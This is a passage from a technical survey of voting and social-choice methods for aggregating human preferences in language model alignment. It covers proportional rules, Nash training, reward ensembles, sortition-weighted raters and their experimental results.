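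No rater can gain by misreporting. Her ranking matters only when the draw picks her, and then she does best by naming her true favourite. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, cite Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem that, when raters may hold any preferences, only random dictatorships have this property and also respect unanimous agreement. (This applies to three or more responses. With two, majority voting has both properties as well.)

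In the 60–40 case, random dictatorship gives the majority the answer it rejects 40% of the time. The average rater gets her preferred answer 52% of the time, compared with 60% under majority rule. That may be acceptable on a question of taste. But if 5% of raters prefer dangerous medical advice, the model will give that advice one time in twenty unless developers use a separate rule to remove it from the candidates first.

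The loss of average welfare can be much larger when the minority's preferences are intense. Suppose 1% of raters value y2 at 1 and y1 at 0, while the other 99% value y1 at 0.001 and y2 at 0. Random dictatorship gives y2 only 1% of the time and achieves about a ninth of the best possible average utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss has no upper limit in such cases. They did not find this pattern in the four sets of real preferences they examined, which included kidney allocation and language model responses, and the loss there was limited.

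Random dictatorship also ignores every choice below a rater's first. If 49% of raters rank the options L, C, R, another 49% rank them R, C, L, and 2% rank them C, L, R, the maximal lottery always picks C, which nobody ranks last. Random dictatorship picks C only 2% of the time, and every rater gets her last choice 49% of the time.

*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) describes voting methods meant to avoid this. They give each voter equal power over a lottery and let voters trade that power for a compromise. One method automates the bargaining over lotteries, and the other lets voters commit to a compromise on condition that others do too. Here, a supporter of L could offer to move her share of the probability to C if supporters of R did the same. Both sides would gain if they prefer a guaranteed second choice to a 50–50 chance of their best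 or worst. The methods need voters to state such conditions, which raters comparing two answers don't do.

### The proportional-alignment axiom

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, turn proportionality into an axiom, a condition that a rule must always meet. Let w(y) be the share of raters who rank response y first, and let π(y) be the probability that the model gives y. A rule satisfies population-proportional alignment if, for every possible set of rankings, there is some α above zero such that

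π(y) ≥ α w(y) for every response y.

Random dictatorship satisfies this with α = 1, the highest possible value. At α = 0.5, every group gets its first choice with a probability of at least half its share of the raters.

No rule can satisfy both this axiom and Condorcet consistency, which requires a Condorcet winner to get all the probability. Two responses are enough to prove this. If 60% of raters prefer y1 to y2, then y1 is the Condorcet winner, so a Condorcet-consistent rule gives y2 a probability of zero. But the other 40% rank y2 first, so the axiom requires y2 to get at least 0.4α, which is more than zero for every positive α.

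The conflict can arise without large majorities or compromise candidates. Kim and colleagues construct such a case. With ten responses, 10.1% of raters rank y1 first, 9.9% rank y2 first, 10% rank each of the others first, and everyone is indifferent among the responses they don't rank first. Then y1 beats y2 by 50.1% to 49.9% and every other response by an even smaller margin. Both the maximal lottery and Borda's rule give y1 all the probability, although almost 90% of raters rank something else first.

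Regularised NLHF technically satisfies the axiom, because it gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce. But in the earlier example, with τ = 0.008 and a 40% minority, α is only about one in 100,000, so the size of α matters much more than whether a rule satisfies the axiom.

### What pairwise comparisons hide

With two responses, first-choice shares are simply preference probabilities, so developers can match them using ordinary comparison data. Wojtowicz and colleagues extend this to many prompts with two options each, for raters whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. Suppose developers fit a Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons and let it choose between the options with the probabilities it predicts. Each rater's average welfare across prompts is then the same as if the system had answered each prompt by drawing a rater and following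 her choice. (Training a language model to maximise the fitted scores makes its choices more extreme, so this does not describe RLHF with a weak penalty.)

With three or more responses, comparisons no longer reveal first choices. Consider two populations:

| Population | Half the raters rank | The other half rank | First choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | c, b, a | a 50%, c 50% |
| 2 | b, a, c | c, a, b | b 50%, c 50% |

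In both populations, raters split 50–50 on every pair. But nobody ranks b first in population 1, while half the raters do in population 2. A method that uses only preference probabilities must treat the two populations alike, so it cannot implement random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues give another example, without ties, in which the same preference probabilities are consistent with first-choice shares of either (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) or (2/3, 0, 1/3).

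Using only pairwise vote totals limits the share a method can guarantee each group. Suppose there are M responses and raters split evenly on every pair. Some response must get a probability of at most 1/M. That response could be the first choice of half the raters, who would then get at most 2/M of their proportional share, or 20% with ten responses. Developers could avoid the problem by asking raters to choose the best of several responses, but they would learn only each rater's favourite among the responses shown.

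### Using each response's worst result

Kim and colleagues start from what the comparisons do reveal. Raters who rank a response first prefer it to every other response, so they are part of its support in every comparison. The response's first-choice share therefore can't be larger than its share in its worst comparison, which Kim and colleagues write as

u(y) = the minimum of P(y≻y′) over every other response y′.

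Their algorithm finds u for each response and gives the responses probabilities in proportion to these values:

π(y) = u(y) / U, where U is the sum of all the u values.

Since u(y) is at least w(y), π(y) is at least w(y)/U. Every group therefore gets at least 1/U of its share. Developers can calculate U for each prompt from the comparisons, so they know this guarantee without knowing anything about the groups.

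With the five raters, blue's worst result is 60%, red's is 40% (against blue) and green's is 0%, because every rater prefers red to green. These add up to 100%, so they are the policy's probabilities, and they match the shares of first choices exactly. The match is also exact whenever there are only two responses.

In the example with three political answers, the match is looser.

| Response | First-choice share | Worst result, u | Probability | Fraction of its share |
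|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 40% | 40% (against C) | 30% | 74% |
| C | 25% | 60% (against L) | 44% | 178% |
| R | 35% | 35% (against L and C) | 26% | 74% |

The u values add up to 1.35, and 1/1.35 is 74%. C gets more than its share because the comparisons don't show whether the 60% of raters who prefer C to L also rank C first. The algorithm therefore gives some weight to lower choices, even though the axiom ignores them.

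A group that the maximal lottery shuts out also keeps most of its share. In the earlier example with four colours, yellow's worst result is 0.1 and the four colours' worst results add up to 1.1, so the 10% of raters who put yellow first get it about 9% of the time instead of never.

The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows, but with M responses every group still gets at least 2/M of its share. For any two responses, u(y) is at most P(y≻y′) and u(y′) is at most P(y′≻y), so the two add up to at most one, and the total U is at most M/2. As the example with even splits showed, no rule that uses only comparisons can always guarantee more. The guarantee is higher in most cases. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues with 20 responses and widely varying rankings, it averaged 34%, against a worst case of 10%.

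A rule can guarantee each group at least a fraction of its share and still give a larger group's favorite response less probability than a smaller group's. Kim and colleagues give an example in which 30% of raters rank y1 first, 10% rank y2 first and 60% rank y3 first. The worst pairwise results are 0.3 for y1, 0.4 for y2 and 0.6 for y3. So y2 gets 31% of the probability and y1 gets 23%, although three times as many raters rank y1 first and 60% of all raters prefer it to y2.

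Paraphrases cause a bigger problem for language models. Suppose red comes in four wordings and the five raters are indifferent between the wordings. Each wording's worst result is still the 40% it gets against blue, so red's wordings now total 1.6, compared with 0.6 for blue. The model answers red 73% of the time, although only 40% of the raters rank it first. The maximal lottery would still always answer blue. Developers would have to group responses by meaning before applying the rule to make the shares meaningful.

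A language model also has too many possible responses to compare one by one. Kim and colleagues therefore train a selector, which takes a prompt and a response and picks the rival response that does best against it. They estimate u as the share of raters who still prefer the original response. They then train the language model toward the resulting probabilities, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so the result again depends partly on which responses the reference policy favours.

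### Raters' mistakes and the β version

Majority rule removes raters' occasional mistakes, but a proportional rule carries them into the output. Suppose all raters prefer one good response to each of 20 bad ones, but pick the wrong response 5% of the time. In its worst pairwise comparison, the good response wins 95% of the time and each bad response wins 5%. If the model gives responses in proportion to these worst results, the bad ones total 100% against the good one's 95%, so the model gives a bad response 51% of the time, although no rater wants any of them. A 5% error rate and a 5% minority with a sincere preference produce the same preference probabilities.

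Kim and colleagues offer a version with an adjustable parameter β, which developers can use to favour responses with high u values:

π(y) ∝ u(y) exp(β u(y)).

At β = 0 this is the original algorithm. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the response with the highest u. A Condorcet winner beats every other response, so its u is above one half and theirs are below. The rule is therefore Condorcet-consistent in the limit. It is not the maximal lottery, because it picks the response whose worst result is best even when preferences form a cycle. Voting theorists call this limit the minimax method.

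The table shows how the probabilities change for the three political answers, for a two-response prompt with a 60–40 split, and for the 20 bad responses.

| β | C | L | R | 40% minority's response | 20 bad responses together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 30% | 26% | 40% | 51% |
| 5 | 71% | 17% | 12% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 88% | 8% | 4% | 8% | <0.1% |
| 20 | 98% | 1% | <1% | 1% | <0.1% |

At β = 5, the mistakes almost disappear, but the 40% minority's response also falls to half its share. A small β is enough to suppress a response that loses nearly every comparison, and it keeps a close contest near the raters' split.

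With two responses and a share p of raters who prefer a to b, the odds of a against b are

π(a)/π(b) = (p/(1 − p)) exp(β(2p − 1)).

This is the formula for regularised NLHF with τ = 1/(2β), except that the raters' own split replaces the odds under the reference policy. Increasing β therefore has the same effect as weakening regularisation, but starts from proportional shares instead of what the model favoured before training. At β = 0, the result is the preference matching that a reward model achieves with a uniform reference policy and β = 1 in the reward model's own formula. The trade-off also appeared in training experiments, where models with a larger β won more comparisons but matched first-choice shares less closely.

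### What a group can gain by misreporting

When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery resists misreporting by a single rater, but Kim and colleagues show that a group can gain far more by misreporting together. Suppose 34.3% of raters rank y1 first, 32.3% rank y2 first and 33.3% rank y3 first, and each group is indifferent between the other two responses. Then y1 narrowly beats both rivals and gets all the probability. If y3's supporters all claim to prefer y2 to y1, y2 beats y1 by 66% to 34%. Preferences now form a cycle, in which y3's probability is proportional to the margin between y1 and y2. That margin is by far the widest, so y3's probability rises from zero to 94%.

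Under the proportional algorithm, the same lie raises y3 from 33% to 37%. Kim and colleagues prove a general limit: a group with a share w of the raters, whose favourite has a worst result of u, can't raise its favourite's probability above

u / (u + 1 − w).

A group gains nothing by ranking its favourite response lower, because this can only reduce that response's u. It can only try to lower the u of other responses by changing how it ranks them. But the supporters of each of those responses still rank it first, so its u can't fall below its first-choice share. The u values of the other responses therefore total at least 1 − w, which gives the formula.

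In the example with three political answers, the limit for L's supporters is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6), or 40%. They can reach it by ranking R above C. C's worst result then falls from 60% to 25%, the u values add up to one, and every response gets its first-choice share. L's supporters gain ten percentage points by lying, but that only brings them up to their proportional share. C's supporters can't gain by lying, because the 44% they get from honest rankings is already their limit.

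The limit is at most (1 + w)/2 for any u. That alone is a weak safeguard, since a 10% group could get up to 55%. But the limit is that high only when nearly all raters prefer the group's favourite to each alternative, so the response has wide support without any lying. If u and w are both at most one half, no lie can give the group's favourite more than half the probability. Random dictatorship is stricter, because no lie can raise a group above its own share, but it needs raters' first choices, which comparisons don't provide.

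### Ensembles that reproduce the raters' splits

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several weighted reward models and a separate language model for each. The ensemble is pairwise-calibrated if, for any two responses, the total weight of the reward models that score one response higher equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer blue to red, reward models with 60% of the weight should score blue higher. The method doesn't require raters' identities or group memberships, but it does require the share of raters who prefer each response, so majority-vote labels are not enough.

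Training one reward model per rater would give perfect calibration but is impractical. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that an average squared error of ε is possible with a number of reward models proportional to 1/ε, however many raters there are. The reason is that if k raters are drawn at random and each one's reward model gets a weight of 1/k, the squared error averages p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of all raters who prefer one response. This is at most 1/(4k). At least one such sample must do as well as the average, so 25 reward models are enough for an average squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of ten percentage points.

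An ensemble can have an average error of this size and still leave out a whole minority. If 10% of raters disagree with all the others on every comparison, an ensemble that leaves them out has a squared error of 0.01.

Another of their theorems, on removing outliers, makes this more likely. It is meant to exclude reward models so far from the population that they might reward behaviour most raters would reject. An outlier is a reward model that disagrees with a randomly drawn rater much more often than the best possible reward model does. In the example, the minority's reward model disagrees with a random rater 90% of the time, and the majority's 10%. A developer who removes every reward model that disagrees more than eight times as often as the best one would remove the minority's. Calibration stays close, as the theorem predicts, but the definition of an outlier doesn't distinguish an extreme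 view from an ordinary one that few raters hold.

Unless P = NP, finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known preference probabilities. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues instead add reward models one at a time, training each on the remaining error. They tested this on four datasets with several judgments per comparison, using reward models built from Llama-3-8B. On new prompts, ensembles of two to four models matched the splits in judgments better than any single reward model that always takes one side could. That is a weak baseline, because a single Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 60–40 split. The ensemble's advantage is that its language models still differ after training, which avoids preference collapse.

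Developers can show users a range of the trained models' answers, combine the answers into one, let users choose the model that suits them, or pick a model at random according to the weights. The last option resembles random dictatorship, but it doesn't guarantee each response a share equal to the fraction of raters who rank it first. In population 1 above, half the raters rank a, b, c and half c, b, a. An ensemble with one reward model that ranks b, a, c and another that ranks c, a, b is perfectly calibrated to them, because both the raters and the models split evenly on every pair. Sampling from the ensemble gives b half the time, although no rater ranks b first, and never gives a, although half the raters rank a first. A perfectly calibrated ensemble can therefore violate even the weakest form of the proportional-alignment axiom. Kim and colleagues' algorithm would give each response a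 third.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on pairs doesn't carry over to larger sets of responses. They also don't recommend calibration for every prompt, and think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues.

### Proportional shares for blocs

If raters rank all the candidates, developers can protect groups that agree on a set of responses but not on a single favourite. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to replace a large number of rankings with k representative ones, each of which could guide its own reward model. One of their conditions is proportionality for solid coalitions, a standard idea from elections with several winners. Suppose k is five and 40% of raters put the same three wordings of answer B above everything else, in any order. Then at least two of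 the five representative rankings must also have those three wordings on top, even if each wording has few first places.

Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that this is always possible and give an efficient way to do it. Preserving the split on every pair is not always possible. With four raters and two representative rankings, they construct a counterexample with 24 responses, although an exhaustive search found none with up to seven. If the responses lie on a line, such as from left to right, and raters like a response less the further it is from their favourite, a single set of representative rankings can satisfy both conditions.

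The protection for blocs doesn't cover groups with less than 1/k of the raters, so with five representative rankings (k = 5), a 19% minority could get nothing. Raters also stop counting toward the bloc if they rank any other response among its three wordings, even if they prefer all three to most alternatives. And the method needs complete rankings, while raters in language model training often compare only two responses at a time.

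## Training experiments with known rater groups

The proofs describe the model that perfect training would produce. To test whether real training produces it, and how well the result serves each group of raters, experimenters need to know each group's size and preferences. Most therefore simulate the raters. They choose both themselves, train a model on the resulting comparisons, and count how often it gives each group's preferred answer.

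### The colour example in a language model

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran the example with five raters and three colours on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Their prompt asks for a favourite colour and stops partway through the answer, so the next word has to be a colour. To make 2,048 training comparisons, they repeatedly drew two colours and one rater at random and recorded which colour that rater would choose. They trained one copy of the model with a reward model and reinforcement learning, and another with the self-play algorithm of Swamy and colleagues. They repeated the experiment without green, and again with the cyclic preferences of Ana, Bob and Carla.

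| Population | Reward-model training | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five raters, three colours | red, probability near 1 | blue, probability near 1 |
| The same raters, red and blue only | blue, probability near 1 | blue, probability near 1 |
| Ana, Bob and Carla | green, probability near 1 | each colour about one third |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat blue as the right answer in the first row because a majority prefers it. The two raters in the 40% minority rank blue last, but self-play produces it every time. The reward model produces the minority's favourite, which is the other three raters' second choice. The minority loses this advantage in the second row, where green is no longer a candidate, as Borda's rule predicts.

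In the cyclic case, the reward-model run happened to settle on green, which is Bob's first choice, Carla's second and Ana's last. Self-play gave all three raters their first, second and last choices about equally often. This is the fairest result in the table, but this population has no persistent minority.

These runs test the theory under conditions that are close to its assumptions and that a developer training on open-ended answers wouldn't have. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy had a starting weight of zero in both methods. For the self-play copy, the training code looked up how often each colour had beaten each other colour in the data, so it didn't need to learn a preference model. The experimenters also replaced a tenth of each self-play batch with colours drawn uniformly at random, so that all three colours kept appearing in training.

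The majorities were also wide enough that sampling was unlikely to reverse them. With three colours, each pair gets about 683 of the 2,048 comparisons, and a 60–40 split almost never reverses in a sample of that size. A 51–49 split would reverse about three times in ten, and self-play would then move towards the colour that fewer raters prefer.

### Film rankings from real people

Kim and colleagues studied the same question using real preferences. They took 1,297 people's rankings of the same 20 films from MovieLens 1M, a public collection of film ratings, and treated everyone with the same favourite film as a group. Each policy was a list of 20 probabilities, one per film, rather than a language model. In each of 50 runs, they drew 100,000 comparisons from the rankings and computed the policy that each method would choose.

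They measured three things. The win rate is the chance that a random rater prefers a film drawn from the policy to one drawn uniformly from the 20. The proportionality level is the α of the proportional-alignment axiom, which is the lowest ratio, across films, of a film's probability under the policy to the share of raters who rank it first. The third is the average probability a group adds to its favourite film by misreporting its other preferences.

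| Method | Win rate | Proportionality level | Average gain from misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-based training | 0.778 | 0 | 0.061 |
| Nash training | 0.771 | 0 | 0.012 |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | 0.599 | 0.487 | – |
| Proportional method, β = 1 | – | – | 0.0009 |
| Proportional method, large β | 0.778 | 0 | – |

A film's win rate against a uniform draw is its Borda score, so no method can beat the reward-based one on this measure except through sampling error. Nash training has a different objective but came within one percentage point, so on these data the choice between the two methods made little difference to how well the recommended film suited raters in general.

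Both methods have a proportionality level of zero, which means the policy never recommends at least one rater's favourite film. The measure is a minimum over films, so it would also be zero if the policy satisfied 99% of raters and ignored one person's favourite. It therefore doesn't measure how many raters' first choices are excluded.

With β at zero, the proportional method gives every group at least 49% of its share. The method guarantees only 26%, because the films' worst pairwise results average 0.189 and add up to about 3.8. However, a random rater prefers the recommendation to a random film 60% of the time instead of 78%. Raising β trades group share for win rate, until the win rate matches the reward-based method's to four decimal places. At that point the two methods probably pick the same film.

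Nash training was much harder to manipulate than reward-based training, and the proportional method at β = 1 was about 14 times harder again. The averages may understate how much a group can gain by lying. When a method puts nearly all the probability on one film, a group's lie usually has no effect but occasionally moves that probability to another film, so an average gain of 0.012 could come from a few groups with very large gains.

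### Proportional training of a language model

Kim and colleagues tested whether the method works in a language model by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. One test again used colours, with ten wordings of the question and ten possible answers. They simulated 1,000 raters by giving each colour a general appeal and adding an equally large random variation for each rater, then drew 10,000 comparisons.

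The other tests used 52,000 prompts from Alpaca-GPT4, a public dataset of instructions. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote two answers, one for each of two groups of invented raters, and the training data contained one comparison between the two answers. In the expertise test, 80% of raters wanted an answer that a schoolchild could follow, and 20% wanted one that only a PhD student in the field could follow. In the style test, 80% wanted a friendly answer and 20% an unfriendly one.

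The table gives the win rate, this time against the model before training, followed by the proportionality level.

| Test | β = 0 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.01 | β = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.616 / 0.088 | 0.688 / 0.024 | 0.696 / 0.018 | 0.843 / 0.0003 | 0.857 / 0.000 |
| Expertise | 0.761 / 0.143 | 0.761 / 0.142 | 0.763 / 0.139 | 0.764 / 0.127 | 0.770 / 0.132 |
| Style | 0.840 / 0.501 | 0.843 / 0.420 | 0.843 / 0.364 | 0.853 / 0.364 | 0.848 / 0.379 |

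Kim and colleagues conclude from the colour test that β controls the balance between winning comparisons and proportionality. The changes go in the right direction, but they are too large for the formula to explain. The formula multiplies each answer's weight by exp(βu), where u is at most one. At β = 0.0001 that factor is at most 1.0001, yet the proportionality level fell by almost three quarters. At β = 1 the formula can lower the level by a factor of at most 2.7, but it fell by a factor of about 300. Something else in the training must explain most of the drop, perhaps errors in estimating u or ordinary differences between runs.

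On Alpaca-GPT4 the trade-off is much fainter, which Kim and colleagues attribute to measurement. In the colour test they could read the probability of each answer directly from the model, but here they had to sample answers and ask GPT-4.1 which group each one suited, and GPT-4.1's errors blur the effect of β. They suggest that developers tune β on a small synthetic dataset instead. The win rates in the style test, between 84% and 85%, are also a sign of a problem, because no answer could win more than 80% of comparisons if every rater always preferred her own group's style.

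Measurement error may not be the main reason minorities got too few of the answers they wanted. With only two kinds of answer, each group's share can be calculated exactly from comparisons, so the method should reach a proportionality level of one at β = 0. It reached 0.143 for expertise and 0.501 for friendliness. If the smaller group is the one that falls short, the 20% who want expert answers got them about 3% of the time, and the 20% who want unfriendly answers got them about 10% of the time. With DPO, the figures were about 3% and 8%. An instruction-tuned model rarely gives unfriendly answers to begin with, and training penalised it for moving away from its starting point, so the reference policy may have reduced this minority's share, as the odds formula for regularised training predicts.

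Kim and colleagues trained every method on a fixed set of comparisons, and left out Nash training because it needs new answers from the model during training. DPO is the only baseline, so the language-model results can't show whether a minority does better or worse under a Nash method. Kim and colleagues describe the results as initial evidence that their method scales, and call accurately measuring proportionality in language models an open challenge.

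### Training for the worst-off group

A 2024 experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues shows that a model can ignore a minority even when its training involves no majority vote. They divided simulated raters of IMDb film reviews into a majority that likes positive reviews and hardly cares about length, and a minority that likes short reviews and hardly cares whether they are positive. A language model trained with a single reward model learned to write very positive reviews and showed no sign of the minority's preference for brevity.

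A short positive review would suit both groups. Suppose the minority is 20% of raters, and raters who don't care choose at random. A short positive review then beats a long positive one by 60% to 40%, because the majority splits evenly and the whole minority prefers the short one. It beats a short negative review by 90% to 10% and a long negative one by 100% to 0%. It is therefore the Condorcet winner and also has the highest Borda score, so neither choosing the Condorcet winner nor choosing the highest Borda score explains why the model ignored length.

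The likelier cause is that the signal for brevity is weak. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to those two contests would add about 2.2 points for a positive review and only 0.4 for a short one. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits how much the model can change, and most of the change will go where the reward is largest. Nash training with the same penalty has the same problem, because its payoff is also much smaller for brevity than for positive reviews.

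Chakraborty and colleagues reported that MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group, outperformed existing methods. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, later repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority's scores got worse as its share of the raters shrank. MaxMin-RLHF brought the groups near parity only when the minority was at least about 20% of the raters. With smaller minorities, it fell well short of a policy trained on the true reward functions.

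The objective doesn't depend on group size, but a small group still provides few comparisons. The theoretical bound on the error of a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If 5% of 2,000 comparisons come from the minority, its model is trained on only 100, and the bound is more than four times as large as the majority's. Training can then optimize strongly for a preference that the minority doesn't have.

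Mukherjee and colleagues reduce this error by assuming that the groups share some underlying tastes. Their reward model has one layer that learns a shared set of traits from everyone's comparisons, and each group has a small set of weights for how much that group cares about each trait. The minority's comparisons then only have to determine those weights. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and single-turn dialogue, this raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF, with the clearest advantage for small minorities.

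The method depends on the groups sharing some traits. If they share none, it reduces to MaxMin-RLHF, and a small minority with unusual tastes is no better off than before. The method also assumes developers know which group each rater belongs to, or can infer it by clustering.

### Selecting raters by lottery

Developers can also keep the training method and change whose comparisons go into it. *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses algorithmic sortition, a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organisers draw members by lottery with quotas so that the assembly resembles the public. The raters come from PRISM, a dataset that links people's preferences among model responses to their demographic details.

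The researchers compared two ways of using the lottery. Hard Panel draws one panel that meets the quotas and trains only on its members' comparisons. Soft Panel keeps all the raters and weights each by their chance of selection. The researchers trained several Llama models with DPO and judged them against a 75-clause constitution that came from a representative panel of Americans. Hard Panel ranked highest, and Soft Panel did better than training on all of PRISM without weights.

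*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which appears to be an earlier version, gives scores for Llama-3.2-1B. The scores average two across the five models tested, so a model's score can be read as how many of the other four it beats on average.

| Model | Average Borda score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.33 | 2.31–2.35 |
| US-Rep | 2.17 | 2.15–2.19 |
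| Soft Panel | 1.88 | 1.86–1.90 |
| All PRISM raters | 1.84 | 1.82–1.86 |
| Before preference training | 1.78 | 1.75–1.81 |

Reweighting with Soft Panel gives a small gain, and its interval only just touches that of the unweighted data. Hard Panel's gain is much larger, although it discards comparisons. Soft Panel was more competitive on another preference dataset, where strict selection discarded much better data. The researchers conclude that the correction is useful, but how useful depends on the dataset.

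The benchmark measures how well a model fits principles that the US public endorses. A model that fits them well could still give a minority answers it dislikes. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the raters and 40% of the public, and prefers answer b where everyone else prefers a. A panel of 50 drawn from 100 raters to match the public would include all 20 members of the group and 30 of the other 80, which corrects b's support from 20% to 40%. A proportional rule would then double b's probability, but the maximal lottery would give b zero probability both before and after the correction. If the group were 55% of the public, correcting its share of the panel would move all the probability to b.

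Under majority rule, sortition matters most when the majority among raters differs from the majority in the public. It can't help a group that is also a minority in the public.

### Deciding whose preferences to ask about

Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often use a language model to predict how people would choose and ask people about only some of the pairs. If the model predicts some people's choices less accurately than others', the training data misrepresent the people it predicts badly before any voting rule applies. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study how to allocate a limited number of human labels in this situation.

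Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) starts with a small model, Qwen3-4B, which predicts each person's choice from a written profile. WAPA uses the average prediction of three other models as an estimate of the truth. If the small model predicts a 90% chance that a person prefers a response and the average is 40%, the expected squared error is 0.49. If the small model predicts 50%, the expected error is 0.25 whatever the average is. WAPA therefore prioritizes asking people about confident predictions that look wrong over uncertain ones.

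It then weights these expected improvements with two settings. One gives extra weight to a group that the developer has designated, and the other to people whose preferences the data currently represent worst. Ding and colleagues tested this on collections of role-played people from different regions. They used a random 10% of these people as the designated group and had enough human labels for 20% of the comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of the resulting labels for the African collection, where 100 means no error.

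| Labels | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Designated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model guesses only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20% human, chosen at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| 20% human, WAPA with equal weights | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 20% human, WAPA with both priorities | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Using both priorities together raised the designated group's accuracy by four points and barely lowered the average. The worst-represented people lost slightly, even though one of the priorities was meant to help them. When Ding and colleagues used only the group priority, at double weight, more than a third of the human labels went to the designated 10%. That group's accuracy rose by 9 to 10 points, but accuracy fell for the average person and for the worst-represented people.

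They then trained models with DPO on the mixed labels and measured how well each model predicted people's choices. With WAPA and both priorities, 20% human labels recovered 75% to 86% of the average improvement from using a full set of true labels. A competing method that recovered 50% to 59% was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points less accurate, so the improvement from a full set is probably about one or two points.

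The choice of priorities had even less effect on the trained models, although it changed the training data substantially. In two regions, Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of the settings, and each accuracy measure varied by at most 0.13 points. This may be because the designated group was a random tenth of the people, with no shared tastes for a model to learn. A group with distinctive preferences might benefit more from extra labels.

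Thirteen people also ranked the models' written answers by how well they suited the person described. The WAPA model's answers had an average rank of 2.30, close to the 2.31 of the model trained on all the true labels and better than the 2.75 of the model trained on randomly chosen labels. However, the model trained on all the true labels ranked first more often, 38% of the time against 27% for the WAPA model.

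The experimenters took the "human" labels in these tests from existing datasets and revealed them on request, and the role-played preferences in the training runs were synthetic. The trained model also receives the person's profile, so it can give different people different answers and nobody has to be outvoted. The experiment shows how labels of uneven accuracy can affect a personalised model, which is a separate problem from how majority rule handles accurate labels.

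### Nash training with several sources of preference

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) extend NLHF to a game with several players, in which the model competes against a mix of its own past versions instead of a single opponent. They also test a version for preferences from different sources, and describe the results as evidence of better alignment when annotators differ.

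Three reward models served as the annotators in that test, and no human raters took part in training. Each reward model trains its own player, so the procedure produces three language models, and Wu and colleagues report a score for each. They started from Gemma-2-9B-it and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge the answers on standard instruction-following tests.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
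|---|---|---|
| Best two-player Nash baseline | 56.1 | 48.0 |
| Several players, one reward model | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| Several players, three reward models | 56.0, 57.6 and 59.6 | 50.3, 50.9 and 51.2 |

The multiplayer versions mostly beat the two-player baseline. Using three sources instead of one helped two of the three models on AlpacaEval and none on Arena-Hard. The convergence proof doesn't hold when the players have different preferences, because one player's gain no longer has to be another's loss. A single judge scored everything, so the results don't show whether any of the three models gave answers that another source's reward model would reject.

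None of these experiments trains a language model with a Nash method on comparisons from real people in known groups and then reports how each group fares. The closest are the MovieLens test and the coffee test by Brodkey and colleagues, which both use real preferences over a short fixed list of options. PRISM records raters' preferences and demographics, so researchers could attempt the missing experiment with existing data. Nash training produces new answers that no PRISM rater has judged, so they would first have to train a preference model on PRISM's comparisons. That model's errors could be largest for the smallest groups.

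## What real preference data show about divided raters

Most real votes from known groups compare language models rather than single answers. On the public leaderboard LMArena, a user types a prompt, sees two models' answers side by side and votes for the better one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, by Hadi Khalaf and colleagues, treats each model as a candidate and computes the maximal lottery from the models' margins against each other. The lottery gives each model a probability of being picked, and the picked model writes the answer.

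Khalaf and colleagues used LMArena votes from April to July 2025 and grouped them by prompt language, because LMArena releases nothing else about its voters. They kept 23 models and four languages, which left 37,109 votes. English accounts for 71% of these, Polish for 13%, Russian for 10% and Chinese for 7%. The maximal lottery on the pooled votes always picks Gemini 2.5 Pro, which leaves a significant performance gap in some languages.

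### How group sizes move the lottery

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate the problem using three models and two groups of users. The table gives the margins, where α is the weight of English speakers in the pooled data.

| Contest | English | Spanish | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 2 against model 3 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Model 1 against model 3 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6(2α − 1) |

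The groups agree on two contests and disagree on the third. Among English speakers, model 1 beats the other two models, while the Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. The pooled lottery depends on α as follows.

| English weight α | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% or more | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 40% | 45% | 9% | 45% |
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |

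Moving two percentage points of weight from English to Spanish takes half of the probability away from model 1. The margin between models 1 and 3 changes smoothly, from +0.012 to −0.012, but once it is negative the pooled preferences form a cycle. In a cycle, each model's probability depends on the margin between the other two. For model 3 that margin stays at 0.6, so its probability jumps from zero to almost half. Once the English weight is below 49%, the lottery changes slowly again.

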